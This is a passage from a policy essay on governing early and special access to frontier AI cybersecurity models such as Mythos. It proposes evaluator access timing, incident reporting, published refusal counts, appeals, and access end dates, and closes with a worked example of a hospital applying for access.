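Borysowski and Górski describe an alternative from medicine, the Compassionate Use Advisory Committee. This international panel at an academic centre advised a large drug company on which patients should receive an experimental drug. Its members included experts in medicine, bioethics and patient advocacy. A similar panel for AI could have the power to refuse requests for early access, and officials could give it any secret information about an applicant.

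### Keeping early use out of the evaluators' way

An AI version of the FDA's rule against interfering with trials would require developers to give evaluators the model no later than the first commercial partners get it. Evaluators would have at least the EU Code's 20 working days to test it, and the developer would not promise anyone a general release date until the evaluators had reported. Good reviews from partners would not count as a safety test.

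The drug record supports this rule well. Early access did the most harm when it came before the trials, as with plasma and tecovirimat, while the ddI case showed that early access and trials can run at the same time. The evidence for AI is weaker, since no known case shows that a promise to customers cut an evaluation short. But the rule is easy to follow, because a developer can serve partners and evaluators at the same time.

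*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further, proposing that outsiders assess a developer's practices and verify its safety claims, using deep and secure access to non-public information. That would cover problems nobody could find by questioning a model, such as the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. A stricter rule could also let evaluators who find a serious danger delay the release for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. The time limit would prevent a mistaken evaluator from blocking a model indefinitely.

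### Reports, counts and appeals

OpenAI requires members of its cybersecurity programme to tell the company immediately if they suspect misuse of their access, but the same terms don't require OpenAI to tell anybody else. The public learned of the Mythos Preview leak from journalists. Both users and developers should have to report serious incidents to the outside authoriser. Yearly reporting, as under right to try, would be far too slow, because another company might match the model before the first report arrived. OpenAI's 24-hour deadline for biology customers is more realistic.

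Confidentiality agreements can stop early users from sharing what they find. Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats* reports that Anthropic initially bound Glasswing partners to confidentiality, which the company says the partners had requested. Anthropic relaxed the rule in May after Congressman Josh Gottheimer urged it to reconsider. Keeping an unpatched flaw secret for a while is reasonable, but the authoriser could still receive the details immediately and publish them after the fix.

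Developers should also publish how many requests they receive and refuse, with broad reasons for the refusals. The FDA's 99% approval rate shows why, since it leaves out everyone whom a manufacturer turned away. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites OpenAI's plan to extend its cybersecurity programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but a count of people admitted also leaves out those who were refused.

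*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes more broadly that AI companies publish a map of how they are governed and a register of their decisions. It argues that this information would be of little use to competitors because it covers governance rather than what the models can do. Counts of refusals should be even less sensitive. For researcher credits, Lavinda recommends tracking when recipients first use their access and whether they continue, which would reveal awards that never lead to research.

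Applicants also need a way to appeal, because vetting sometimes goes wrong. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher whom Anthropic had already approved describes passing OpenAI's identity check, then being told that the company couldn't verify them or that their account was ineligible. OpenAI's support staff replied that the process "does not support retries or appeals", though a colleague on the same team got in after a few tries. One thread can't show how common this is, but OpenAI's current help pages acknowledge that some users lost access because of a fault in its verification process and had to reapply, with no guarantee of getting it back. Some rejected applicants can now try again, but support staff still can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it.

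Anthropic lets applicants reapply, which helps someone who sent the wrong document but not someone whose correct document a reviewer misread. An appeal should go to someone who had no part in the original decision, and that person should give a reason for their ruling. Without such a procedure, people can only appeal to the public, as Josh Hardy's family did.

### Ending special access, or avoiding it

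Special access should end when the public can use the same capability. It has no purpose after that, and someone could steal a forgotten account. Expanded access to a drug usually ends when the FDA approves it, because patients can then get it on prescription.

General release can't be the only trigger, because the developer decides when it happens and it may never happen. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop the strong safeguards that a general release of such a model would need. It released Fable 5 a week later. Each permission should therefore also have scheduled reviews, perhaps every six months. Users who have built their defences around a model also need some notice. Kembery and colleagues suggest that governments consider how to help people who lose access.

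Many applicants don't need direct access to the model. A developer should offer finished reports or patches wherever these meet the need, because fewer partners could then leak direct access. This rule also rests on the reasonable assumption that a report is harder to misuse than a model. No developer has published leak rates that would test the rule.

### How other proposals compare

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would divide AI systems into three tiers. Access to the most capable would require a legitimate need, a verified identity, logs and a means of revoking access, so that every use can be traced to someone accountable. Anthropic and OpenAI already ask for most of this. The proposal also sets a ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system, whatever the access rules. The nearest equivalent for drugs is the FDA's power to put trials on hold, and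 access rules for AI can't replace such a power.

The two 2024 papers on governing model access recommend that developers commit themselves in advance. Kembery and Reed also suggest assessing each group of users and, if the evidence is unclear, first observing how the group uses the model through a closely monitored service. Kembery and colleagues called for published criteria within a year. Anthropic's terms now give considerable detail about who gets access but are vaguer about who loses it, since Anthropic can withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

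A forum post, *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, suggests that the major developers and the government agree on one group of organisations that gets every new model early. Each member would regularly publish its opinion on whether the model was safe. These opinions would only be advice at first, and over time people would learn which members judge well. Later, a release might need the support of a large majority of members.

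This would tell the public much more than Glasswing does now. But the organisations judging a model would also be ones that want to use it, and their interests could bias them in different ways. A member with exclusive access gains from every month its competitors wait, while one that hopes for early access to the next model may not want to criticise this one. Members' reports would usefully add to the work of trained evaluators, but a vote by members would be a poor substitute for that work.

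In the comments, a critic argues that the plan would concentrate power, because organisations will count as trustworthy only if established institutions vouch for them. Skilled attackers also have a strong incentive to pass the vetting, while busy defenders may give up. The post's author replies that members would have the model to themselves for only two or three months, and that a few dozen organisations are much easier to monitor than the whole public. The critic concedes that the concern would shrink "somewhat" if the public later got everything the early users had, but considers that a big assumption. Fable's restrictions suggest the critic is right to doubt it. An end date would answer much of this objection, provided the developer couldn't keep renewing the same members' access.

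Developers could ignore all of these proposals unless a legislature adopted them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 whose full title mentions independent evaluation and reporting. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

### Cost, delay, favouritism and false reassurance

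Outside review costs money, so the panel should let the developer decide who gets ordinary defensive access and check a sample of those decisions. If a thorough review takes 20 hours and a full-time reviewer works 1,800 hours a year, reviewing 500 applications for the most dangerous permissions would take about six reviewers, while reviewing 100,000 organisations would take more than 1,100.

Applicants, especially small ones, also face costs. Output-only services would spare them some of the security requirements, and other organizations could help them meet the rest. *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina* (Starks, 2026) describes a six-month federal project that connects rural hospitals with technology companies for free security services. A pilot in one state doesn't show that companies would do this for every hospital, or how long they would continue.

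Delay is a serious objection when a head start lasts only months. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* warns that the 30-day government review could hold up new capabilities for companies that depend on having them early. Evaluators and vetted defenders can work during the same weeks, which avoids some of the delay. While Anthropic reviews applications for its higher tiers, it also gives applicants lower-tier access if they qualify. An emergency route could follow the FDA's, which gives permission first and handles the paperwork later. Since an attacker could fake an emergency, the quickest help should come through a security firm that the developer has already approved.

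Government involvement can bring favouritism. When the administration let more than 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again in June, it didn't explain how it had chosen them (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Sam Altman supported safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". In October, Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) still found it unclear which models the government's framework covered and whether it barred developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Leaving the choice to developers doesn't remove the problem, because defenders then depend on a company's private decisions (*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*). Publishing the selection criteria and the number of organisations chosen, by size and sector, wouldn't prevent favouritism but would make it easier to spot. An appeals process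 would let organisations that were unfairly refused access challenge the decision.

The hardest objection to answer is that official access may give false reassurance. Kembery and Reed warn that badly implemented access policies could reduce the appetite for legislation without making access any safer. OpenAI doesn't expect its vetting to stop all misuse. As a partial remedy, the authoriser could test the vetting by submitting fake applications with forged documents and publishing how many succeeded. This would measure how well the programme detects impostors, but it would not catch a genuine employee who later misuses their account.

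### A hospital asks for access

Suppose a 200-bed hospital has four security staff. They learn of a possible flaw in the software that stores the hospital's X-rays and want to use Mythos to check whether an attacker could exploit the flaw to reach patient records.

They should first see whether finished output would be enough. Claude Security scans code the customer owns, and the hospital doesn't own this software. The hospital could ask the software's maker to run the scan, or use one of the security tools that partners are building on Mythos. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* lists hospitals among the users of such tools. The hospital could also hire a security firm whose staff use Mythos and send it a report they have reviewed. Anthropic aims to decide on that kind of service in about a week, and a firm that already had approval could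 start immediately. This would probably be enough for most hospitals.

If the team wants to confirm the flaw itself on a test copy, it can apply for Defense Access, which Anthropic says suits most operators of critical infrastructure. The target for a decision is two days, and the outside panel would play no part. From 15 December 2026 the staff would also need a login method that resists phishing (tricks that get people to hand over their passwords), which a hospital with old equipment may find harder than completing the application form.

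Writing a working exploit requires Red Team Access. Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply, so the hospital would hire a firm to apply. The panel would ask whether the hospital had authorised the test, whether the test system was separate from patient care, and when the work would end.

Suppose Anthropic rejects the hospital's application for Defense Access because its documents carry its parent company's name. The hospital would learn the reason, and a different reviewer would consider its appeal. The refusal would appear in the published figures even if the appeal succeeded. Meanwhile, the security firm could continue its work.

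Once approved, the team would report any suspicious login to Anthropic and the authoriser within 24 hours. It would tell the software's maker about the flaw immediately, and other hospitals once a fix was available. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* mentions a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched with industry in July, and the team might use that too. The hospital's access would end after, say, 60 days, or sooner if a public model could do the same work. The staff's satisfaction with Mythos would not affect its safety evaluation.

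The hospital would still have to install the patch. In *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos* (Becker's Hospital Review), the chief information officer of University Hospitals in Cleveland predicts that hospitals will have to update their systems continuously and automate their testing to keep up. An executive at Corewell Health in Michigan assumes that capabilities like Mythos's will become widely available, and is preparing to withstand and recover from attacks as well as prevent them. This hospital has only four security staff, so its most useful step in the first week may be to cut the X-ray system off from the rest of its network until the patch arrives.
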